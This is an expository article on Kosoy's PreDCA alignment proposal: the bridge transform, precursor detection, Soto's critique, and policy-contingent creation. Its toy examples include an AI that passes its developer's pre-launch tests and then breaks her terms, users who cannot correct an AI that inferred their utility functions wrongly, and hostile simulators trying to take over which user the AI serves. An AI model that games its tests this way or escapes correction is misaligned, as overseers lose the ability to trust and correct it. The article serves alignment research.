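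*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing the transform. When the lamp is on and both programs would output 1, the original ("liberal") transform allows two possibilities. Either the physical state leaves both bottom rows open, or it leaves only the last row open, in which case something must be running Q. The new ("conservative") transform starts from the possibilities in which the physical state settles as little as it can, so it keeps the first possibility and drops the second. The AI can therefore conclude that the universe isn't running Q. This means it can count some programs as bad and try to prevent them from running.

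The new version still doesn't let the AI be sure of an output that nothing has computed. For example, an AI can't be certain that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nobody ever multiplies the two numbers or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. But it can narrow down the answer, just as it could use rough reasoning to find out whether an experience would be unpleasant without running a simulation detailed enough to create someone who has the experience.

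### Which programs are agents

A universe runs a great many programs, and most of them have no goals. To decide whether a program is an agent, and what it wants, Kosoy's method compares it with policies chosen at random. For a utility function *U*, let

*g*(*U*) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by *U* as the program does).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, *g* is 10. The method then subtracts *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. The higher *g*(*U*) − *K*(*U*) is, the better *U* explains the program's behaviour.

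The subtraction is necessary because every program perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly what it does. Suppose a program chooses between a red and a green fruit 20 times and always takes the red one, which appears on the left or right at random. Only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences of choices collects that much red fruit, so *g* is 20. If "collect red fruit" takes 5 bits to describe, the score is 15. The utility function "make exactly these 20 left-or-right choices" also has a *g* of 20, but it takes about 20 bits to describe, so it scores about 0.

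The program doesn't have to be perfect. If it took the red fruit 17 times out of 20, about one random policy in 776 would do at least as well, and the score would be 9.6 − 5 = 4.6. This matters because the AI has to recognise humans, who often fail to get what they want. Kosoy grants that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, but thinks the AI could resolve this arbitrarily or in some cautious way.

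A commenter on a summary of PreDCA pointed out that people make a huge number of choices over a lifetime. If those choices outnumber the bits needed to describe the person's brain, the utility function "act exactly as this brain would" might score higher than any goal the person pursues imperfectly. The commenter assumed that all policies are equally likely. If random policies instead come from a prior that favours short descriptions, and the brain takes *B* bits to describe, the probability of drawing the brain's own policy is about 2⁻ᴮ. So *g* can't be much more than *B*, and subtracting the *B* bits needed to describe the utility function leaves a score of about zero.

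### Who counts as a precursor

The AI now has a list of agents in each hypothesis. Kosoy calls the agents responsible for its existence its precursors. In a hypothesis Θ, an agent H is a precursor of an agent G if H has some policy σ such that G's program does not run under the counterfactual "H follows σ". The AI imposes this counterfactual by keeping only the possibilities in Θ in which H follows σ, which works only if Θ leaves H's policy open.

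Suppose a programmer must press a button to start G, and a caretaker who knows nothing about the project has a key to the room with the fuse box.

| Programmer | Caretaker | Does G's program run? |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Leaves the power on | Yes |
| Presses the button | Cuts the power first | No |
| Never presses it | Leaves the power on | No |
| Never presses it | Cuts the power first | No |

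The programmer is a precursor because "never press the button" is one of her possible policies. If the AI imposes that policy, only the bottom two rows remain, and G's program doesn't run in either. The caretaker is also a precursor, because imposing "cut the power first" leaves only the second and fourth rows, and G's program doesn't run in those.

The definition of a precursor covers every agent that could have prevented G's program from running, even one that did not help to create G or had never heard of it. It excludes agents that could only have switched G off after it started. The programmer's cat might qualify because it could have chewed through a cable, and so might distant aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. Kosoy recognised that an AI using this definition alone might try to assist every human who ever lived, and perhaps some earlier hominids.

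If Kappa is inside Mu's simulation, then Mu is a precursor of Kappa, because Mu could have chosen not to run the simulation. A narrower definition that required H to have written G's program, or to have wanted G to exist for its own sake, might miss a creator that was careful about how it arranged G's creation.

### From precursors to the user

Kosoy suggests choosing the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. To measure how much one agent, G, affects another, H, the AI supposes that G acts at random for a while and calculates how much information H's later observations would contain about those actions (their mutual information). If G displayed 100 random bits and H read them all, the mutual information would be 100 bits. The AI can measure H's effect on G in the same way.

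These measurements let the AI find agents that G can affect and that can affect G in return within some time *t* after G starts. The user is, roughly, the precursor with the smallest *t*. The figures below are invented, except for the eight-year minimum for a round trip of eight light-years, which follows from the speed of light.

| Agent | Could it have prevented G from existing? | Shortest time for an effect to go from G to the agent and back |
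|---|---|---|
| Programmer at the keyboard | Yes | 10 seconds |
| Caretaker, who hears about G from the programmer | Yes | A few hours |
| Aliens four light-years away | Yes | At least 8 years |
| A new program that G writes and runs | No | A thousandth of a second |

The last row shows why the AI can't choose by closeness alone. G could create an agent with simple desires, give it a very fast connection, and then serve it instead of the programmer. Limiting the choice to precursors rules this out.

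The programmer can read every symbol that G displays, but G can't detect every nerve signal in her brain. Kosoy therefore considered fixing *t* in advance at a value that only the user should meet, and then choosing the agent that exchanges the most information with G within that time. In a later version, every agent within a set threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. The developers would presumably have to make sure that only one person was within the threshold, since otherwise the AI might discard the true hypothesis.

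She also sketched a way to find causal connections by applying the bridge transform twice. The first application gives the programs that are running, and the second gives the programs that affect whether the first ones run. There are two natural ways to set up the second step, and she wasn't sure which was right.

The original proposal used closeness and also sorted precursors into three classes: humans would be "benign", hostile simulators "malign", and cats and other non-human agents in the AI's ordinary past "irrelevant". The AI could tell them apart using each precursor's *g*, its apparent computing power and a rough model of the human brain. It would discard every hypothesis that contained a malign precursor, then combine the utility functions of the benign precursors. The AI could settle differences between the remaining hypotheses by a vote over policies, with each hypothesis weighted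 by its prior probability.

Kosoy admitted that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. She also worried that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual gaps. Another of her concerns was that an AI confident it had identified the right people would obey them only as far as the utility functions it inferred for them required. If the AI got those functions wrong, its users might be unable to correct it.

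### Can hostile simulations get through?

Researchers worry that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, an optimiser inside the AI with its own goals. Kosoy's AI would use learning only to find hypotheses and calculate its policy from them. She suspects that a mesa-optimiser could therefore arise only inside a hypothesis, where it would look like Mu. If so, an AI that discards hostile simulation hypotheses would also avoid mesa-optimisers.

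A commenter replied that a realistic AI can't check every hypothesis, so it will need shortcuts, and an optimiser could arise in them. Kosoy answered that the AI would use an algorithm that mathematicians had proved, or at least had good grounds to conjecture, would converge on the right hypothesis. That would answer the objection, but Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved such a guarantee when they introduced physicalist agents.

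Kosoy has also argued that the AI might not need to look for malign precursors. If the AI and its user live in the same universe and can each see what the other sees, a simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely would have to simulate the user in detail too. The user should then find the simulation hypothesis as plausible as the AI does. Because the AI's beliefs would be compatible with the user's, it would still be serving the right person.

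This argument rests on an unproved theorem about when physicalist agents come to agree. Kosoy listed two gaps in it. A simulation might contain a copy of the user that is too crude for the AI to recognise as an agent. The theorem might also require the AI and the user to have similar utility functions from the start, in which case it would assume part of what PreDCA is supposed to achieve.

### Soto's critique

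Martín Soto published a critique of PreDCA in 2022. His main technical objection was that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which is a larger set than the programs that are running. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a formal system, and another tries to prove the system consistent by finding a model of it. At most one of them can succeed. Suppose also that the universe runs only the first. If the AI supposes a different output for the second program, it must also suppose a different output for the first, and therefore a different physical world. The AI then wrongly concludes that both programs are running.

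Kosoy accepted part of this: she holds that any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human. Soto then described a program that simulates a person who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction, and that outputs whether the person screamed. Its output is tied to that of the simple search for a model, so Soto asked whether running the simple search would bring a person into existence.

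Kosoy said it would not. A person, simulated or not, involves many other computations, including everything they think and do before the shock. The simple search determines only whether there is a scream, so the bridge transform would not detect the other computations. Soto was satisfied with this answer. It implies that the AI would detect an agent only if the universe determined much of that agent's behaviour, which also explains why a crude copy of the user might go unnoticed.

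Soto worried most about hostile hypotheses. The AI has to consider an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one, and he doubted that any procedure designed by humans could remove every hostile one. He thought a model of human cognition wouldn't help much, because a simulator could resemble a human as closely as the AI's search allowed. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought such a model was necessary, because selecting by causal closeness would mostly be enough.

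Soto suggested that a simulator could get around this by reading the AI's outputs faster than the simulated user does. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, including the user's replies, or the AI's observations will refute it. The simulator therefore can't push the user outside the threshold. If the simulator is also inside the threshold, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it. Soto also thought that the variety of possible attacks made a complete defence unlikely. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where protocols withstand many kinds of attack as long as certain assumptions hold. The comparison shows that variety alone doesn't prevent a complete defence, but PreDCA's developers have not yet worked out which assumptions they need, as cryptographers have for their protocols.

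Soto also objected that an AI serving the preferences of people alive today might fix those preferences in place for good, including some that later generations would regret. Kosoy didn't consider this a meaningful concern. They seem to disagree about ethics here, since the AI would also serve a person's preference for humanity to keep developing morally, if that person has one.

He also criticised the monotonicity principle and expected removing it to take a theoretical breakthrough. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed it with a fairly small change to the bridge transform, about three years after Kosoy proposed PreDCA. A related complaint still applies to physicalist agents, which have no notion of how many copies of a program are running and so can't treat two identical people in pain as worse than one. Kosoy defends this by arguing that nobody can say where one copy ends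 and another begins. For example, a computer that performs every step twice to guard against errors might contain one copy or two.

### What became of PreDCA

Kosoy (2023) renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She still described it as hypothetical and said that most of the work on her wider research programme, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, lay ahead. In a later comment on that work, she wrote that the programme still had more open problems ready to work on than it had researchers.

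A commenter there, who disclosed being married to Kosoy, regarded the proposal mainly as a proof of concept. In the commenter's view, it showed that basic questions about agency could lead to a new plan for alignment, and better plans would probably follow. The commenter also expected that other researchers might borrow parts of the proposal long before anyone built the whole system, though with weaker guarantees. Another commenter pointed out that Kosoy's newer measure of agency might give low scores to short programs that optimise very effectively. Kosoy agreed and said that a realistic measure would have to account for computing time.

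The name has apparently changed again, to computational superimitation (COSI). A critic worried that hardly anyone understands the theory's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she and her research group, CORAL, do hope to build one on this basis. They would first want to develop the theory much further and test its assumptions on scaled-down models, using interpretability tools to examine the models' internals. They would go ahead without stronger evidence only if other developers were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She said her group would support a global moratorium that also applied to its own work, but would not wait for an academic consensus without one.

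## What policy-contingent creation does to detection

To find its precursors, G supposes that some other agent H follows a different policy and checks whether its own program still runs. G could do this easily for the programmer and the caretaker because the hypothesis left both of their choices open. When Kosoy first described the test, she pointed out that it fails if a hypothesis implies that H creates G. Such a hypothesis contains no case in which H does anything else, so G has nothing to check.

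### Supposing what a hypothesis rules out

A reader asked Kosoy why this was a problem, since G's program surely wouldn't have run if H had refused to create G. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian counterfactuals work differently. In a hard counterfactual, her name for the usual kind, G keeps only the cases in the hypothesis where the supposed condition holds and never adds new ones. People often add cases when they ask "what if she had refused?", because they imagine a world much like ours in which one thing went differently.

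In Kosoy and Appel's formalism, a hypothesis is a set of measures, each spreading a total weight of at most 1 over the possible cases. If a measure belongs to the set, so does every smaller one. To impose "H refuses", G keeps only the measures that put all their weight on cases where H refuses. If H creates G in every case, the only measure left is the one that gives every case zero weight. Kosoy said it was unclear what to do with this result.

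Neither of two possible rules for identifying precursors works. Under the first, G counts H as a precursor if G's program runs in none of the remaining cases. When no cases remain, this is trivially true, so H qualifies. But if the hypothesis also implies that a stranger in another city was asleep at the time, imposing "the stranger was awake" leaves no cases either, so the stranger qualifies too. The second rule adds the requirement that at least one case remain, which excludes the stranger but also misses H.

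G can use hard counterfactuals to compare its own future actions because, Kosoy thinks, it can safely be assumed to have Knightian uncertainty about them. But H's decision is usually in the past, and G may have learned a lot about it. At the least, G has learned that it exists. If G ruled out every case in which it doesn't exist before looking for precursors, it would rule out every case in which H refused, and it couldn't detect a creator under any hypothesis. Kosoy avoids this by applying the test to the hypotheses in G's prior, before G updates on its existence. G can still make that update for other purposes.

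### Three hypotheses about one creator

Suppose that H wants G to keep certain terms. G's life is worth 0.6 to it if it keeps them and 0.9 if it breaks them, and a world in which H never creates G is worth 0.2. Kosoy distinguishes three kinds of hypothesis about H, which these invented figures help to compare:

- **Certain creation:** H creates G whatever G's policy is.
- **Open creation:** H may or may not create G, whatever G's policy is, and G has no probability for either.
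- **Policy-contingent creation:** H predicts G's policy perfectly and creates G only if G would keep the terms.

| | Certain creation | Open creation | Policy-contingent creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case if G keeps the terms | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst case if G breaks the terms | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| What G does | Breaks them | Has no preference | Keeps them |
| Cases left after imposing "H refuses" | None | G would keep them; G would break them | G would break them |
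| Does G detect H? | No | Yes | Yes |

When G's creation is certain, G breaks the terms and can't detect H. This is a problem for the later version of PreDCA, in which G discards any hypothesis without exactly one user. If H is the user, G would discard even a true hypothesis.

Under open creation, G can detect H, because the hypothesis includes cases in which H refuses. But non-creation is also the worst case for both policies, so nothing G does can guarantee more than 0.2. Kosoy says this is liable to make the hypothesis "effectively falsified". It stops affecting G's choice, as a refuted hypothesis does, even though G's existence doesn't contradict it. Suppose G gives certain creation and open creation a probability of one half each. Keeping the terms is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and breaking them is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Open creation adds 0.1 to both sums, so G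 breaks the terms, as it would if it had never considered open creation.

Detecting H is therefore not enough. Even if G adopted H's utility function, the worst case under open creation would be that H never launched G, which would be equally bad whatever G's policy was. So under this hypothesis, G would have no reason to serve H, even after identifying her as the one to serve.

Open creation can still affect G's choice if G might have a life worse than non-existence. If a third policy led to a life worth 0.1, G would avoid it because it would guarantee only 0.1. But a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences, can't rank any life below non-existence under the monotonicity principle, which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later removed. Kosoy and Appel show that the principle requires such an agent to treat its own non-existence as the worst outcome.

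Policy-contingent creation avoids both problems. G's policy affects what G can guarantee, so the hypothesis still influences its choice. H also refuses if G would have broken the terms, and then G's program doesn't run. Kosoy thought it plausible that an AI's creation would depend on its behaviour in this way, and relied on infra-Bayesianism's existing treatment of Newcomb's problem to handle it.

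### Why G must leave its own policy open

Under policy-contingent creation, G detects H only if G hasn't yet fixed its own policy. If G first supposes that it keeps the terms, the only remaining case is the one in which H creates it. If G then also supposes that H refuses, no case remains, just as when creation is certain. The only evidence that H could have refused is what would have happened if G had adopted a different policy.

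In Kosoy's scheme, G therefore applies the bridge transform without first imposing a policy on itself. She noted that, as a result, G can't detect any precursor whose *existence* depends on G's policy. A precursor must be one of the agents that exist under the hypothesis, which requires the universe to be running that agent's program. In the example, H exists whatever G's policy is, and only H's choice varies. But if an agent exists under some of G's policies and not others, the transform can't establish that the agent's program is running, because G has Knightian uncertainty about which policy it has.

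Some of the agents this excludes are ones G should ignore. Suppose G could write and run a successor, S. S exists only if G's policy is to write it, so S never appears on the list of agents. In most cases S would fail the test anyway, because it could not have stopped G from starting. But suppose H refuses to create G if G would write S and S would do harm. Then supposing that S is harmful makes it less certain that G is created. Leaving S off the list means G doesn't have to decide whether S, which G itself wrote, influenced G's origin.

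The same exclusion can hide a real creator. Suppose an investor owns an AI, the builder, that would write G and then decide whether to release it. She predicts G's policy and runs the builder only if G would keep to her terms.

| Agent | Exists if G would keep the terms? | Exists if G would break them? | Could it have prevented G from existing? | Does G detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
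| Builder | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Successor that G writes only if it keeps the terms | Yes | No | No | No |

G finds the investor and misses the builder. That does no harm if the investor is the person G should serve, but it would matter more if the undetected creator were hostile. For instance, a simulator like Mu might exist only because of something G's policy leads to, and a search for hostile precursors would then miss it.

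G could find the builder if, before applying the transform, it assumed that it keeps the investor's terms. But then it would fail to find the investor, because the hypothesis contains no case in which she turns down a G that keeps her terms. PreDCA also makes it hard for G to fix its policy first, because G needs a utility function to choose a policy and gets that function from its precursors.

Kosoy's definition also leaves aside agents that exist only with some probability. She said that a more careful analysis would have to deal with them.

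### Bystanders who predict G

Kosoy doesn't discuss bystanders, but her definition has an odd implication for them. Suppose a bystander predicts G's policy as perfectly as H does, writes the prediction in a notebook and affects nothing else.

| G's policy | H's choice | What the onlooker writes | Does G's program run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the terms | Create G | "Keeps" | Yes |
| Break the terms | Refuse | "Breaks" | No |

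If G imposes "the onlooker writes 'breaks'", only the second row remains, and G's program doesn't run in it, so the onlooker counts as a precursor. H's choice matches the notebook in every case the hypothesis contains, so a hard counterfactual can't show which of them G's existence depends on.

Mistakes by the onlooker would distinguish it from H. Suppose the onlooker is wrong 10% of the time. Imposing "the onlooker writes 'breaks'" then also leaves some cases in which G would keep the terms and H creates it, so the onlooker no longer has a policy that stops G's program from running. H still has one, even if H also makes mistakes, because G never runs when H refuses to create it.

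Someone else might also be predicting G perfectly. For example, under a hypothesis about a simulated world, one program might compute G's policy and pass the answer to many others. G would then need another way to choose among them, such as the causal closeness that Kosoy uses to pick out the user.

### Which of G's acts can the terms concern?

The figure of 0.6 for keeping the terms assumes that G imposes its policy in every world, including those where H never creates G. An updateless agent does this. Kosoy and Appel decided against it for physicalist agents, because such an agent would be responsible for what its copies do when someone runs them with fake memories. An agent has to trust its memory to learn, so they could not prove learning guarantees for such an agent.

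Their alternative, which they call tentative, uses only real memories. A history of G's past actions and observations is real if the universe has run G's program at every earlier stage of it. When G considers a policy, it imposes the policy's response to a history only where that history is real.

Kosoy and Appel don't apply this rule to an agent's creation, but it changes the example. Suppose the terms concern something G will do in its second year. In a world where H refuses, G has no first year, so no second-year history is real there. When G considers keeping the terms, the rule still allows a world in which G's program would have broken them and H therefore refused. The worst case for keeping the terms falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Breaking them also guarantees 0.2, so G is indifferent. G still detects H, because the search for precursors doesn't impose a policy on G, but the hypothesis is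 as useless to G as open creation is.

This is the failure of pseudocausality that affects the Nirvana trick, and a small error rate has a similar effect here. Suppose H always creates a G that would keep the terms, and 10% of the time creates a G that would break them. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats contradictions as the best possible outcome, so let any branch in which G contradicts the prediction be worth 1. Keeping the terms then guarantees 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and breaking them guarantees 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27. G keeps the terms again, but by a margin of only 0.01.

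If the terms concern G's first act, no earlier stage needs to be real, so the rule imposes G's policy even where H refuses. Keeping the terms is again worth 0.6. But the output of G's program at its first step can now be inferred from H's refusal, so under the bridge transform the universe counts as running that step, even though H never created G. The definition of a precursor doesn't specify how much of the program has to run, so it leaves open whether H's refusal still counts as preventing G's program from running.

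### A penalty for complexity

Kosoy offered several ways to deal with hypotheses of certain creation. The simplest is to hope they won't matter, because such a hypothesis might need extra bits to specify that H chooses to create G, and a simplicity prior would then give it less weight.

Whether this helps depends on what else is in the prior. Suppose G gives certain creation a weight of *w* and policy-contingent creation the remaining 1 − *w*. Keeping the terms is worth 0.6 under both. Breaking them is worth

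0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*,

which is more than 0.6 if *w* is above 4/7. If the two descriptions are equally long, *w* is one half and G keeps the terms. If certain creation is just one bit shorter, *w* is two thirds, breaking the terms is worth about 0.67, and G breaks them.

It isn't obvious which description is shorter. Certain creation has to specify what H does, while policy-contingent creation has to specify how H's choice depends on G. Open creation has to specify neither, but it can't override certain creation however much weight it has, because it adds the same value to both policies. Keeping the terms is worth 0.6*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) and breaking them is worth 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), so G breaks them for every *w* above zero, even if certain creation carries a penalty of a thousand bits. The penalty can change G's choice only if the prior also contains a hypothesis that gives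 G a reason to keep the terms.

Deterministic physics doesn't by itself make creation certain, because a physicalist hypothesis can fix the laws of nature and still leave open what H's program outputs. But if G has enough computing power to run H's program and see that it outputs "create", G would rule out refusal under every hypothesis that contains H, however simple the alternatives were. Wei Dai raised the same problem for Kosoy's 2015 formulas, and the limit on computing power that Kosoy suggested in reply might be needed here too.

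### Coarser hypotheses

Another repair is to let G consult hypotheses that leave more open. A coarsening of a hypothesis allows everything that the hypothesis allows and possibly more. "H creates G at noon", for example, has the coarsening "H creates G at noon or not at all". Kosoy first suggested examining coarsenings that are not much more complex to describe than the original. She later sketched a procedure for what she calls a soft counterfactual:

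1. Take every coarsening of the hypothesis in G's prior, each with its prior weight.
2. Impose the supposed condition on all of them together.
3. Rescale what is left so that its total weight is 1.

Suppose that certain creation has only one proper coarsening, open creation, and that leaving out H's choice makes the description two bits shorter. Open creation then has four times the weight of certain creation, so its share is 4/5 and certain creation's is 1/5. When G imposes "H refuses", certain creation contributes nothing and open creation contributes up to 4/5. G rescales this to 1, finds that its program doesn't run, and detects H.

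A real prior would contain many more coarsenings, including "anything may happen", which is a coarsening of every hypothesis and among the shortest to describe. If it is 50 bits shorter than certain creation, it has about 10¹⁵ times the weight. After rescaling, it would hold almost all the weight, and under it G might run even if H refuses. Kosoy's original condition only excludes coarsenings that are too complex, so it doesn't exclude this one. G would also need a limit on how much a coarsening may leave open, and Kosoy doesn't propose one.

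The choice of limit would decide who counts as a precursor. Aliens too far away for anything they do to reach Earth before G starts are not precursors if the hypothesis includes the speed of light. Under a coarsening that leaves out the speed of light, they might have invaded in time, and G would then count them among the agents that could have stopped it. A human asking the same question would want to change H's decision and keep the laws of physics, but the definition of a coarsening doesn't distinguish between the two.

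Coarsening can also remove H from the list of agents. Kosoy and Appel prove that a coarser hypothesis never gives more information about which programs are running and may give less. So if G leaves too much open about what H does, G can lose the evidence that H exists.

It also matters whether G mixes hypotheses before or after applying the bridge transform. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when program P outputs 1 under one hypothesis, and exactly when P outputs 0 under another. Each hypothesis implies that the universe is running P. If G first mixes the two in equal shares, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever P outputs, and the transform no longer detects that P is running. The prior as a whole avoids this problem because each hypothesis in it describes the physical world in its own terms, so Kosoy and Appel have to apply the transform to each one separately before mixing the results.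 Kosoy's sketch of soft counterfactuals doesn't specify whether G should do the same with coarsenings.

### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy's idea is to apply the bridge transform twice, which doesn't require G to suppose that H refuses. G could apply it once to find out whether its own program is running, treat the answer as if it were a physical fact, like whether the lamp is on, and then apply the transform again. The second application picks out the programs whose outputs determine whether G's program runs.

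Under open creation, G's program runs if H's program outputs "create" and doesn't run if it outputs "refuse". The second transform therefore correctly shows that H affects whether G exists. As a check on the method, Kosoy notes that if G asks what affects the running of *all* programs, the second transform returns exactly the programs that are running, as expected.

Kosoy was undecided between two ways of setting up the second step, and they can give different answers. After the first transform, G has a set of possible outputs for all programs together, and it must extract the part about the programs it is asking about. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when P and Q give the same output, and it is on because both output 1. What does the lamp reveal about Q?

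- If G ignores P, Q's output could be 0 or 1, so the lamp reveals nothing about Q.
- If G fills in P's actual output, Q's output must be 1, so the lamp reveals it completely.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the second method never gives less information than the first, but this doesn't establish that it is the right one for finding creators. If P is G's program and Q is another agent's, the second method might lead G to count that agent as running where the first would not.

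Even with this settled, the double transform would not correct the original fault. If a hypothesis fixes H's output as "create", H has that output in every case where G runs, so H counts as affecting G's existence under the transform. But without Knightian uncertainty, so does every other program whose output the hypothesis fixes, including one that adds 2 and 2. Under policy-contingent creation, the onlooker with the notebook would be a problem again, because the fact that G runs determines what the onlooker writes as well as what H chooses.

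### Creators who predict badly or not at all

Policy-contingent creation works so well in the example partly because H never misjudges G's policy. Suppose instead that H judges it correctly with probability *r*, and that G's hypothesis represents this directly. Keeping the terms is then worth 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), and breaking them is worth 0.9(1 − *r*) + 0.2*r*.

| H's accuracy | Keep the terms | Break the terms |
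|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

G keeps the terms if *r* is above 7/11, or about 64%. Detection is less sensitive to accuracy. Even at 50%, where H's predictions are no better than chance, H refuses in some cases, and G never runs in those. So G can detect a poor predictor without having any reason to do what the predictor wants.

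A fallible H creates a new technical difficulty, because the weights left after imposing "H refuses" don't add up to 1. When *r* is 0.9, they total 0.9 if G would break the terms and only 0.1 if it would keep them. G can rescale them, as in a soft counterfactual, but the definition of a precursor doesn't include that step.

The difficulty is clearer if H makes no prediction and creates G with a known probability, such as 0.7. Breaking the terms is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and keeping them is worth 0.48, so G breaks them. Imposing "H refuses" leaves a weight of 0.3. If G rescales this to 1, it detects H, and it would do so even if H had a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. G would fail to detect H only if that chance were exactly zero. A tiny change in G's beliefs could therefore determine whether it detects a creator.

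Rescaling a known probability is ordinary conditioning, which can mistake a correlation for influence. Suppose storms cut the power on 1% of days, and a gardener stays at home on exactly those days. If G conditions on the gardener staying at home, only stormy days remain. G's program doesn't run on any of them, so G would count the gardener as a precursor because of the weather. Evidential decision theory seems to make the same mistake in the smoking lesion problem. If the hypothesis leaves the gardener's whole policy open, G can suppose that the gardener stays at home whatever the weather. Its program still runs on clear days, so G correctly doesn't count the gardener as a precursor. This is a good reason for Kosoy to want Knightian uncertainty about H's policy, but it also means that knowing H's probabilities can make H harder to detect correctly.

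Some real developers come close to policy-contingent creation. If a programmer tests G before launch and would cancel the launch if it failed, her choice depends on how G behaves in the tests, which is enough for G to detect her. In terms of its own utility, G then has a reason to pass the tests but not to keep her terms afterwards, since passing the tests and then breaking the terms would earn it 0.9.

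Many people who start an AI predict nothing about it. Someone who installs an assistant because it came with a new computer would have installed almost any other assistant. If G's hypothesis implies that she installs it, G can't detect her with a hard counterfactual. If the hypothesis leaves her choice open, G can detect her but has no reason under that hypothesis to help her. For G to serve a user like this, Kosoy's scheme would need a soft counterfactual that changes the user's decision and leaves most of the world unchanged. It would also need a way to stop the possibility of non-creation from determining every worst case.
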